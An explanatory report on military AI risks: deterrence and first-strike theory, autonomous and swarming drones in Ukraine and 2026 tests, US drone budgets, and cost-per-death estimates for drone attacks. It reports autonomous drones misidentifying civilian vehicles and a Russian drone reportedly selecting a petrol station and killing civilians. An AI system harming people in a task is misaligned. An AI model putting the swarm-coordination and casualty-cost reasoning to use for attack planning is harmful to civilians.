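# Military AI risks in the intermediate term: autonomous drones, automated strategic command and AI-accelerated weapons research

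## Three military uses of AI and what makes a weapon destabilising

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, and many of these, such as planning supplies or predicting when an engine will need repair, endanger nobody. Three uses are more worrying: drones that choose their own targets, software that speeds up or takes over decisions at the top of the chain of command, and AI that shortens research into new weapons. Each could contribute to deaths on a very large scale, and none requires AI that is generally more capable than humans.

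An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone is an old example. Its operators send it over an area where they expect enemy radars but don't know their exact locations, and it searches for one and dives into it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) reports at least 24 models of such drones in 16 countries, some of which can attack vehicles or individual people.

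In strategic command, most of the software is decision support, which sorts intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions while a human formally decides. An example would be a program that reads radar and satellite data during a crisis and advises a general to put missiles on alert. Nuclear forces do not seem to use AI this way. The News (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, citing the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that AI in nuclear command is probably limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring.

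The simplest example of AI-accelerated weapons research is a hostile biologist who uses AI to pick out the most dangerous viral genomes. Governments can also use AI to speed up work on missiles, sensors or codebreaking, and their rivals may worry about this work long before it produces results.

All three uses belong to the intermediate term, the period in which AI is strong enough to change warfare but does not yet surpass humans in general. The period is defined by AI's capability because its dates are hard to predict. In a 2017 survey, researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, but about a tenth of them expected it as early as 2023.

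### Where the grouping comes from

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts possible AI disasters by how powerful the AI is and whose action or error causes the harm. It distinguishes three levels of power. Narrow AI may beat people in one field but cannot improve itself, "young" AI is somewhat above human level, and "mature" AI has taken over the world. The risks listed under narrow AI include swarms of killer drones, a robotic army that receives a wrong command, a failure of the software behind nuclear deterrence, and AI that advances other weapons of mass destruction. The list also includes hacked power grids, self-improving ransomware and addictive computer-made drugs. The grouping into three military uses keeps only the military entries.

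The word "narrow" describes today's general-purpose models poorly, but this matters less because Turchin and Denkenberger expected many of the same dangers from human-level AI that does not improve itself. A bigger problem is that they defined a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, and they thought killer drones were more likely to add to global instability than to cause such an event alone.

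Later work used a lower threshold of harm. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) asked whether military AI could help to kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. They judged this unlikely for autonomous weapons on their own in the near term, but considerably more plausible where AI interacts with nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for charitable donors, likewise treats autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" for wars between great powers.

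Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a government which sends machines in place of soldiers faces less political backlash at home for starting a war. Well-matched rivals might then drift into small clashes more often, and some of these could escalate. By this argument, better weapons increase the danger, even if they kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.

### Deterrence and the power to strike back

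Much of the risk therefore depends on relations between armed states, and above all on deterrence. A state deters an opponent by convincing it that an attack would bring more losses than gains. Nuclear powers do this by threatening to retaliate, but an attacker might destroy the weapons needed for retaliation. A state has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to hit back. This is why nuclear powers put missiles in submarines, in hardened silos and on trucks that move around.

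The American economist Thomas Schelling and other Cold War strategists drew conclusions from this that can seem counterintuitive. They thought the safest arrangement was one in which each side could still devastate the other after being hit. Missile defences could make matters worse, because a shield too weak to stop a full attack might stop the smaller retaliation of a country that had already been hit. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on this tradition, traces the 1972 American-Soviet treaty against missile defences to that reasoning. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that even a cap on missile numbers can backfire, because stability depends on how many missiles each side would have left after the other had fired.

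### When striking first pays

Daniel Ellsberg set out the problem in a small table when he was an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. The version below uses invented numbers. Zero stands for no nuclear war, and −100 for the loss to a state that is attacked first.

| | State B waits | State B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State A waits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −100, B: −20 |
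| State A strikes | A: −20, B: −100 | no entry: a state that strikes gets its blow in first |

Both states like peace best. Now suppose that A sees a probability *q* that B is about to attack. If A waits, its expected loss is 100 × *q*. If A strikes, it loses 20 for certain, because some of B's weapons survive and hit back. Striking is the lesser evil once *q* passes 20 per cent. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, named this threshold the "critical risk" and gave the general formula:

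critical risk = (no war − strike first) ÷ (no war − strike second)

If B moves its missiles into submarines that A cannot find, A's loss from striking first might rise from 20 to 90. A would then have to be 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense, and an ambiguous radar signal would hardly be enough. If A then acquires AI that finds many of those submarines, its loss might fall to 50. A would then need to be only 50 per cent sure, even though neither government has become more aggressive.

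Ellsberg's example was a plan to station unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would be useful in an American first strike, but a Soviet first strike would destroy most of them on the ground, so they would add little to retaliation. The Soviet Union would have more to fear from waiting and the United States would have more to gain from striking first, so each side's critical risk would fall. A weapon is destabilising in this sense when it is much more useful for striking first than for retaliating.

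The table doesn't show where *q* comes from. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, thought that each side's fear could increase the other's. He gave the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

This spiral proved surprisingly hard to derive mathematically. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) describes how Schelling first tried a game much like the table above and found no escalation. Both sides waited below the critical values and struck above them. He then built a second model around warning systems, which can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, so a side that increases sensitivity out of caution becomes more likely to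 attack by mistake, and the other side responds by doing the same.

This settles down only if the two sides' responses, multiplied together, come to less than one. If each side adds half a percentage point to its own risk of mistaken attack for every point it sees in the other's, the product is 0.25, and an initial shock of one point grows to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 1.3 points, and stops there. If each side adds 1.2 points, the product is 1.44 and the risk climbs with every round.

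### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. Arms race stability means that neither side feels pressed to build up quickly to avoid falling behind. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) treats crises and arms races as products of the same fear over different periods of time. Within hours or days, a frightened state can raise its alert level. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed the aircraft. Within months, a state can move weapons, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned of an American study of a first strike. Over years, it can build new weapons. A mistaken belief about the other side's abilities can cause any of these reactions as readily as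 a correct one.

Acton ties both kinds of stability to the fear of a nuclear first strike. A somewhat wider idea of arms-race stability is useful for AI in weapons research. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a lead in AI could speed up progress in AI itself and in other technologies, until that lead undermined a rival's deterrent. The rival would have reason to build up well before then.

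Critics object that wars come from political quarrels and not from the technical features of missiles. Acton accepts this and claims only that once a quarrel has become severe, it is better if nobody feels compelled to shoot first. That seems right, but it means analysts can use the payoff table to find the weapons that would make a bad crisis worse, not to estimate how often bad crises will occur. The table also leaves out panic, poor advice and garbled messages.

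### Four ways to disaster

AI can make leaders more tempted to use a weapon deliberately if it makes a first strike seem likely to succeed or a war seem likely to bring few losses. It may also tempt governments to give up some control on purpose. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could gain credibility because humans had less power to call them off.

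Accidents can happen without any such intention, for example when a sensor misreads what is in the sky, a program malfunctions, or an officer acts without authority. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, limits how much human supervision helps.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate step has an unintended effect on the opponent. It is harder to foresee because everyone may be acting as they meant to. SIPRI (2025) gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker wants an advantage in a conventional war, but the victim concludes that somebody is dismantling its nuclear deterrent.

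Finally, small groups may acquire the means of mass killing. Deterrence works poorly against a sect or a terrorist cell with no territory to threaten. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the AI in such a case need not malfunction, since it may be following its user's instructions. A group could also do damage indirectly. Maas and colleagues raise the possibility that a third party tricks two nuclear states into fighting each other.

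Real disasters will often mix these categories. The distinction is still useful because a telephone line between two presidents may stop inadvertent escalation but will not stop a terrorist.

### Counting deaths and following the chain

Catastrophes vary widely in scale, so it helps to separate three tiers: over ten thousand deaths, over a million, and over a hundred million. The atomic bombs of 1945 belong to the lowest tier, having killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. Maas and colleagues give these figures and also report estimates from American war plans. The 1955 plan would have killed some 60 million people in the Soviet Union, which falls in the middle tier. The 1962 plan would have killed about 285 million in the Soviet and Chinese bloc, which falls in the highest. Ellsberg later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide, including deaths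 from fallout in neutral and allied countries. None of these estimates included famine caused by smoke blocking sunlight, an effect whose size scientists still dispute.

Four things have to happen before a piece of military software leads to any of these figures. First, the capability has to exist in the field. Second, somebody has to use it, or it has to fail. Third, the conflict has to spread. Fourth, people have to die in large numbers, which depends on the weapons used and on how well the victims can protect themselves.

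AI that hunts for submarines could bring the death toll into the upper tiers only if several things happened in sequence. The sensors would have to find submarines in a noisy ocean, a government would have to act on the result or its rival fear that it will, and the clash would have to grow into a nuclear exchange. Each step needs its own evidence. Other routes to mass casualties can be shorter, since an engineered pathogen or a massed drone attack on a city could kill tens of thousands without any wider war.

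### The case that AI steadies a crisis

AI could also be stabilising. In Schelling's model, the two sides arm themselves against attacks that neither is planning, so better information should correct this. SIPRI lists better situational awareness and better-informed decisions among the benefits that armed forces see in AI. A warning system that missed fewer bombers and raised fewer false alarms would ease the trade-off that drives the spiral. In terms of the table, a state that can see that nobody is attacking it has a low *q*, which favours waiting.

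The main doubt is whether AI will leave enough time for checking and political judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* grants that AI may improve analysis and detection, but warns that some automation may shorten that time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects competition between states to push in that direction. Software good at recognising harmless objects may also be good at recognising hidden missile launchers. This would reassure its owner but lower the critical risk, the perceived chance of attack above which striking first seems better than waiting. Which effect is larger probably depends on the system, who owns it and how many minutes a commander has. Theory alone can't settle the question, so the evidence has to come from actual wars, false alarms and experiments.

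## Autonomous drones in Ukraine and the move to swarms

Most of the evidence on self-guided drones in combat comes from the war in Ukraine. In one attack, a Ukrainian team tried for the third time to hit a building in Borysivka. Russian jammers had defeated the earlier attempts by breaking the radio link between pilot and drone. This time the pilot, Lipa, flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a secretive venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, Lipa and a colleague compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had found the target. Lipa then flipped a switch and software flew the dive, so the drone no longer needed its radio link when it lost the signal on the way down.

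People picked the building, so the Bumblebee was not acting as an autonomous weapon, which selects its targets as well as attacking them. Software can now select targets too, though armies seldom use it that way.

### From launch to impact

A drone first has to reach the right area. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers, follows a list of coordinates that its crew uploads beforehand. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, it keeps to this route with a satellite receiver and a tiny motion sensor. Both armies jam satellite signals, and the motion sensor can't replace them for long because its errors build up. If the sensor misreads acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the error in position after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.01 × *t*², or 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A camera can correct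 the drift. Software compares the ground below with stored satellite images and resets the drone's position when it finds a match, although this works badly over snow, water and other surfaces without landmarks.

The next step is detection, in which a neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures marks objects in the video with a label and a confidence score. It can fail when the battlefield looks different from the pictures. In June 2026 the Pentagon ran a trial in which drones from several companies had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some of the drones proposed attacks on white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on its earlier training to spot white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. Human commanders rejected the targets, according to a Bloomberg article that InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian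 news site, carried in translation.

Choosing a target among the detected objects is a separate step, and in Ukraine a person usually still does it. The last step is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone to its target without a radio link to a pilot. The operator marks a patch of pixels on the screen, and the software finds that patch in each new frame and adjusts the drone's course to stay on it. This is the easiest of the four jobs because the software doesn't have to recognize a tank, only follow something a person has already marked.

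How often Ukrainian forces use each function is hard to establish. Lorenz Meier, who runs the drone software company Auterion, told Bloomberg that drones with its technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. In a few hundred of them, AI also helped to identify the target. Meier has a commercial interest in promoting the technology, and a representative of the Ukrainian armed forces would not comment on the numbers. Even by his count, most of the "autonomous" strikes were like Lipa's, with the machine taking over late.

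### Why jamming favours autonomy

A drone's radio link to its pilot is most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres before the target, when the pilot most needs it. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so as the drone flies away from its pilot and towards a jammer near the target, the pilot's signal gets weaker and the jammer's gets stronger. If the pilot is 10 kilometres behind the drone, the jammer is 100 metres in front of it, and both transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger by a factor of (10,000 ÷ 100)², or 10,000. Hills and buildings make this worse, because a drone that dives towards the ground often drops out of the pilot's line of sight.

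Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for one hit falls from about seven to 1.3. These figures are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and they may overstate the software's benefit. A pilot hands over control only after a drone has survived most of the flight and has its target in view, while the figure for manual flight may include drones that crashed much earlier.

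Jamming is a good explanation for terminal guidance but a weaker one for letting a drone pick its own target, because both sides can also avoid jamming by flying drones on a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind them. Jammers don't affect the cable, and the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. Each drone also still needs a trained pilot, and trained pilots are scarce.

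If jammers reach further out, a drone may lose contact with its pilot before anyone has seen the target. Its software then has to find the target as well as steer, or the drone is wasted. Defenders also have a reason to automate. Jamming doesn't stop a drone that flies without a radio link, so they have to shoot it down, and a person can aim at only so many drones at once. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones in which humans are involved only at the last step.

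### What makes a swarm

MIT's *2ADS Autonomous Drone Swarms*, an engineering roadmap, reserves the term "swarm" for aircraft that work together on a task with little human intervention, whether there are a few of them or thousands. Journalists often use the word for any large drone attack. A hundred Shaheds flying towards Kyiv are not a swarm by the roadmap's definition, because each follows its own route regardless of what the others do.

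Drones that coordinate can hit more targets than the same number acting independently. If ten drones attack ten vehicles and each picks one at random, the chance that no drone picks a given vehicle is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. On average, three or four vehicles escape even if no drone misses. Drones that divide the targets among themselves can hit all ten. They commonly do this by auction. The software on each drone calculates how quickly it could reach each target and broadcasts that time as a bid, and the lowest bidder takes the target. If a drone then crashes or runs out of battery, the others repeat the auction.

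The other advantage is shared sensing. A single scout with a good camera can find targets for a group of cheaper drones that carry little besides explosives. Ukrainian forces use software from the company Swarmer that works roughly this way. After a person assigns the target area, a reconnaissance drone maps a route and the strike drones coordinate the timing of their attacks among themselves. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported that such a mission takes three people instead of the usual nine. The software also adjusts when a drone fails. Swarmer had tested it with up to 25 drones and planned trials with more than 100.

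Needing three people instead of nine is a real saving, but it is still far from one person commanding an army of robots. Swarms also bring back part of the jamming problem that autonomy was supposed to solve, because the drones have to communicate with one another, usually by radio. These links are shorter than the link to a distant pilot and so harder to jam, but if a swarm loses them, its drones can no longer coordinate. Someone at a company in the Pentagon's trials told Bloomberg that it was difficult to get the radio links right. The defence official added that fitting enough computing power into a small drone was another obstacle.

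### What the tests of 2026 showed

In the summer of 2026 Auterion gave Bloomberg's reporter a demonstration on a farm in Maryland. Five small quadcopters took off from a cornfield and formed a V. Their target was a working British tank from the Cold War at the other end of the field. The operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone, chose five patches of pixels on the tank and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges, and one drone caught fire.

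One person thus commanded five drones, but that person had picked the tank and the five spots on it. The company's first live-fire test was similar but smaller. Auterion (2026) announced in January that a single operator in Florida had used three drones with armour-piercing warheads to destroy three inflatable tanks at the same time. The tanks did not move or use jamming. Auterion has since flown two swarms of 11 drones each, but in Ukraine, drones with its software still attack alone.

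British companies went further in Wales. Two of their eight quadcopters scouted ahead while the others tracked targets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). The swarm found and proposed the targets, and a human approved the strike. The Pentagon wants much the same from its own competition, Swarm Forge, for which it has selected 27 participants. A defence official described the human role there as "on the loop", because drones can detect and attack a target autonomously while a commander confirms the choice. If the attack can't go ahead without that confirmation, the phrase is misleading, because the human is in the loop.

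In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone struck a target that nobody had confirmed during the flight. The small BAE Systems drone, running software from the company Scaleout, flew over a snowy range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. But Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, noted that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. People had also set the mission's other limits and started it. InternetUA reported that a pilot stood by on a link that stayed open throughout, but never had to step in.

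By the definition used for the Harpy, this was an autonomous weapon. How much control the humans kept depends largely on what is inside the line they drew on the map. Drawing the line comes close to choosing the target if the area holds only enemy vehicles, but if it holds a village, the crucial choice is left to the ranking software. The Swedish range held no village, so the test showed that the function works in easy conditions but gave little evidence about mistakes.

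Kokhanovskyy said that ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without a human making the final decision. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this, and its rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal pointed out that Kokhanovskyy wants those rules to change. He therefore has a reason to present the technology as ready, and officials have an equally good reason to keep quiet if he is right, since the attack would have broken their rules.

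Most of the larger numbers come from plans. *Sweden to field fast-tracked ‘swarming drone' capability, says defence minister* (Jennings) reports the minister's statement in January 2025 that software from the manufacturer Saab would let one soldier control up to 100 small drones. The Western tests of 2026 suggest that companies can demonstrate closer to three to eleven drones per swarm with weapons or realistic targets. That number could rise quickly, since adding a drone to working software takes little work. The white pickups are a reason to doubt that target recognition will improve as fast, and a commander who has to check a hundred proposals will check each one less carefully than if there were five.

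### The American build-up and its missing money

The United States has reorganised its drone programmes around the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The group absorbed Replicator, a Biden administration initiative to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones, mainly for a possible war in the Pacific. DAWG received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that the money was for research and development, including software that coordinates drones from different makers. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, put the total request at about $74 billion when other drone and counter-drone programmes are included.

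Only $1 billion of the group's request was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending bills by simple majority. A budget analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* said that the Pentagon planned to spread this sum over five years. That would be about $11 billion a year, still a roughly fiftyfold increase.

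Congress has shown little interest in paying for it through reconciliation. In June the House Appropriations Committee gave the group $1 billion and called that route "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk. The armed services committees of both chambers left the whole $350 billion reconciliation request out of their bills, Federal Budget IQ reported. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

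Senate appropriators proposed replacing some of the money the same month. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for the group in the regular budget. If this comes on top of the $1 billion the Pentagon had requested there, the group would get about 7 per cent of the original plan, which would still be nearly 18 times its 2026 budget. The committee objected to one-off payments rather than to drones. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it argued that companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders, which such payments don't provide. It also said the government had committed only half of the defence money in the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it.

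The group's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, visited a special forces unit that was exercising with six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills. He wants to pick one or two and train everybody on them. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026) reported that his main worry about losing the money seemed to be the effect on this standardisation. To use drones together, an army needs people, spare parts and common controls, which it can lack even if it buys ten thousand drones in a year.

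In April 2026 Southern Command, which is responsible for American operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It will use aerial, surface and underwater drones against drug cartels and in crises such as natural disasters. DefenseScoop could not get a date for when it would be fully operational (*Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess*). A few days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a permanent command for autonomous warfare, but didn't make clear whether he meant the same one. The Senate's defence policy bill would go further and permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary.

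The same bill would write limits on such weapons into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and the system would have to record why it selected a target (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two thirds. President Trump has separately ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them.

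### Russia and China

Russia is also learning from the war. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that carried an Nvidia processor and could search for targets by itself. In July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental targeting system reportedly struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the drone selected the station independently. It counts the attack among the first confirmed cases in which AI used lethal force without live human oversight.

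That is hard to establish from outside. Investigators can recover a processor from the wreckage, but they can't tell from it alone whether somebody had marked the petrol station before launch. If the drone did choose the station, the error resembles the one with the white pickups, except that no commander was there to reject the target.

China has no comparable combat record, but it has tested large swarms for years. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised about 200. Such broadcasts reveal little about how the drones would cope with jamming or with targets that hide, so they don't prove China is ahead of the companies in Maryland and Wales. China's lead in manufacturing is much clearer. Chinese factories make most of the world's small civilian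 drones, and both Russia and Ukraine depend on Chinese motors, batteries and other parts. In a long war between great powers, the ability to replace thousands of lost drones every week might matter more than the quality of the swarming software.

This kind of competition weakens arms-race stability. Marks justified his budget partly by what he had seen in Ukraine and the Middle East, and Chinese planners can watch the same wars and read the American request. Neither side can inspect the other's software, and a remotely piloted drone may look identical to an autonomous one in a satellite photograph, so each government has to guess how autonomous the other's drones are.

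### Does autonomy make war easier to start?

The argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues that machines make war easier to start has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Autonomous weapons let a government fight with fewer of its own soldiers at risk.
2. The prospect of dead soldiers is one of the main things that restrain governments from using force.
3. No other cost rises enough to replace that restraint.
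4. Therefore, governments that have such weapons will use force more often.

When both armies have drones, as in Ukraine, the machines seem to add to the risks soldiers face rather than reduce them. CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties, including as many as 325,000 deaths, and Ukraine between 500,000 and 600,000 casualties. Ukrainian officials attribute most of the recent losses to drones. Drones have replaced many artillery shells, but infantry still has to hold the ground, now under constant observation. Supply trucks many kilometres behind the front are also in danger.

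A defender of the argument could reply that most of these drones still needed a pilot, and that fully autonomous ground and air forces might one day replace the infantry, though nothing in the 2026 tests comes close. A better reply is that leaders decide whether to go to war based on the losses they expect, which may be far lower than the losses they suffer. The Russian government appears to have expected a short campaign in 2022. A president whose generals promise a quick victory with drone swarms could make the same mistake, despite the casualty figures from Ukraine.

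The second premise fits some governments better than others. Russia's leaders have accepted enormous losses, so robots would not remove a very strong restraint on them. American presidents are more sensitive to military deaths. Since 2025 American forces have carried out many deadly strikes on boats they accuse of smuggling drugs, with little danger to their own people. This supports the idea that low risk makes force more attractive. But the United States already had crewed jets and remotely piloted drones for such attacks. Autonomy would make the attacks cheaper and allow more of them at once, which is a smaller change than the argument requires.

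As for the third premise, cheap drones also make attacking more expensive, because they help the defender. Marks complained that an enemy can use a $100,000 drone against a $2 billion ship. Invasion fleets and tank columns offer many expensive targets, so a defender with thousands of drones could make an invasion of Taiwan, for instance, much more expensive. Ukraine has held most of its territory against a larger army partly because of cheap drones. In June 2025 it also used small drones to damage bombers deep inside Russia, so even a distant attacker has to expect retaliation.

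Attackers also benefit from cheap drones. A Shahed costs between $20,000 and $50,000, while a missile of similar range can cost over $1 million, and Russia uses this saving to bombard Ukrainian cities. Cheap drones probably make it harder to seize and hold land and easier to hurt a country from a distance. If so, the threshold argument is weak for invasions but much stronger for raids, punitive strikes and attacks on opponents who can't hit back.

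Small attacks of this kind can still escalate, but a clash between machines may also be easier to end. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then called it off, saying that about 150 Iranian deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players in wargames were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but also reacted less violently when they lost a drone.

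These two effects work against each other. If autonomy tripled the number of clashes between rivals and halved the chance that each one escalated, the overall danger would rise by half. The danger would instead fall by a third if clashes doubled and the chance of escalation dropped to a third of its previous level. The wargames tested remotely piloted aircraft, so they don't show how a government would react to an attack that no human on the other side had ordered. It might accept that the software was at fault, or it might treat that explanation as an excuse.

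## Could drone swarms kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction?

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from technology, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. In it, the head of a fictional company presents a palm-sized drone that can identify a person by their face and kill them. He says a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of Congress and student activists. Diplomats saw the film that month at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and it drew over two million views online.

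The film began as an idea of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell compared autonomous weapons to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same loop. He said that anyone using a few dozen drones may as well hire pilots, but nobody can find pilots for tens of thousands. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) similarly argued that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them. On this view, the death toll from autonomous weapons grows with the number of drones rather than the number of operators.

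This is right about pilots, but a drone force also needs people to build the drones, store them, keep them charged, move them within range and launch them. Even Swarmer's three-person teams in Ukraine have to get their drones to the front. The scale of the killing therefore depends on factories, transport and how many drones reach people.

### One drone for every person

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin estimated the cost of killing everyone with drones. He assumed ten billion people, one drone for each, and drones that never miss. At about $30 each, the price of the cheapest camera drones in 2018, the drones would cost $300 billion, which he thought too much even for a superpower. He thought a superpower might pay $100 billion for a strategic weapon, about the cost of a new series of nuclear submarines, which would allow $10 per drone.

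Turchin thought mass production could bring the price down that far. He used a manufacturing estimate in which a thousandfold increase in output cuts the cost of each unit to a seventh, a fall of roughly 18 per cent each time output doubles. A drone that costs a little under $10 in bulk would then cost about $1.30.

He concluded that drones could cause a global catastrophe only under four conditions:

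- Superintelligent AI arrives late, compared with narrower AI and cheap manufacturing.
- Drones become extremely cheap. Turchin's abstract requires less than $1 each, his later discussion less than $10.
- Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
- Armed forces adopt swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

Even then he put the chance that drones alone would cause human extinction at only about 1 per cent, which looks more like a guess than a calculation. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

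The condition that superintelligence is delayed holds by definition in the intermediate term, but the price condition is far from met. A toy with a camera can't search a city for people, and the small attack drones used in Ukraine cost about $500. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives the same price for a terminal guidance add-on. A drone that both flies and finds people by itself would probably cost $1,000 or more today, a hundred times Turchin's figure of $10.

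### Counting the drones that miss

Turchin's calculation also leaves out every drone that crashes, gets lost or hits a wall. A more realistic estimate multiplies the number of drones by the chance of success at each step:

deaths = drones launched × chance of arriving × chance of finding a person × chance of killing

Suppose an attacker launches a million drones that cost $500 each. Three in ten get through the defenses, half of those find a person, and half of those kill the person they find. The chance that any one drone kills is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, so 75,000 people die, about as many as in the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. The drones cost $500 million in total, or about $6,700 per death. These probabilities are invented, and the table shows how the results change if they are wrong.

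| Change to the example | Deaths | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 75,000 | $6,700 |
| One drone in ten arrives | 25,000 | $20,000 |
| Nine drones in ten arrive | 225,000 | $2,200 |
| People take shelter, and one arriving drone in ten finds somebody | 15,000 | $33,300 |
| All three chances are 0.9 | 729,000 | $690 |
| Each drone costs $1,000 | 75,000 | $13,300 |

Every version exceeds ten thousand deaths, but none reaches a million. With the original probabilities, killing a million people would take about 13 million drones and $6.7 billion. Killing a hundred million would take 1.3 billion drones. Killing everyone alive would cost over $50 trillion, well over ten times the world's annual military spending.

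The war in Ukraine offers a rough check on the figure of 0.075 deaths per drone. In April 2025 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter article. The CSIS estimate of Ukrainian casualties works out at about 140,000 a year, and Choussat attributes 80 per cent of the war's casualties to drones. If that share applies to Ukrainian casualties, Russia used roughly 13 drones for each Ukrainian killed or wounded. Perhaps one casualty in four is a death, which would mean around 50 drones per death, compared with 13 in the example.

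The comparison is crude because the 1.5 million includes drones that only carry cameras, many of the others attack vehicles, and soldiers at the front are much harder to reach than shoppers in a street. Still, it suggests that the example does not especially favor the defender.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, estimated a far lower cost in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He assumed a $100 drone, doubled the price to cover delivery, and gave each drone a 50 per cent chance of killing. That makes $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. His cost per death is about a seventeenth of the $6,700 above, mostly because he assumed fewer drones would fail. The higher chance of success accounts for a factor of 6.7 and the lower price for a factor of 2.5.

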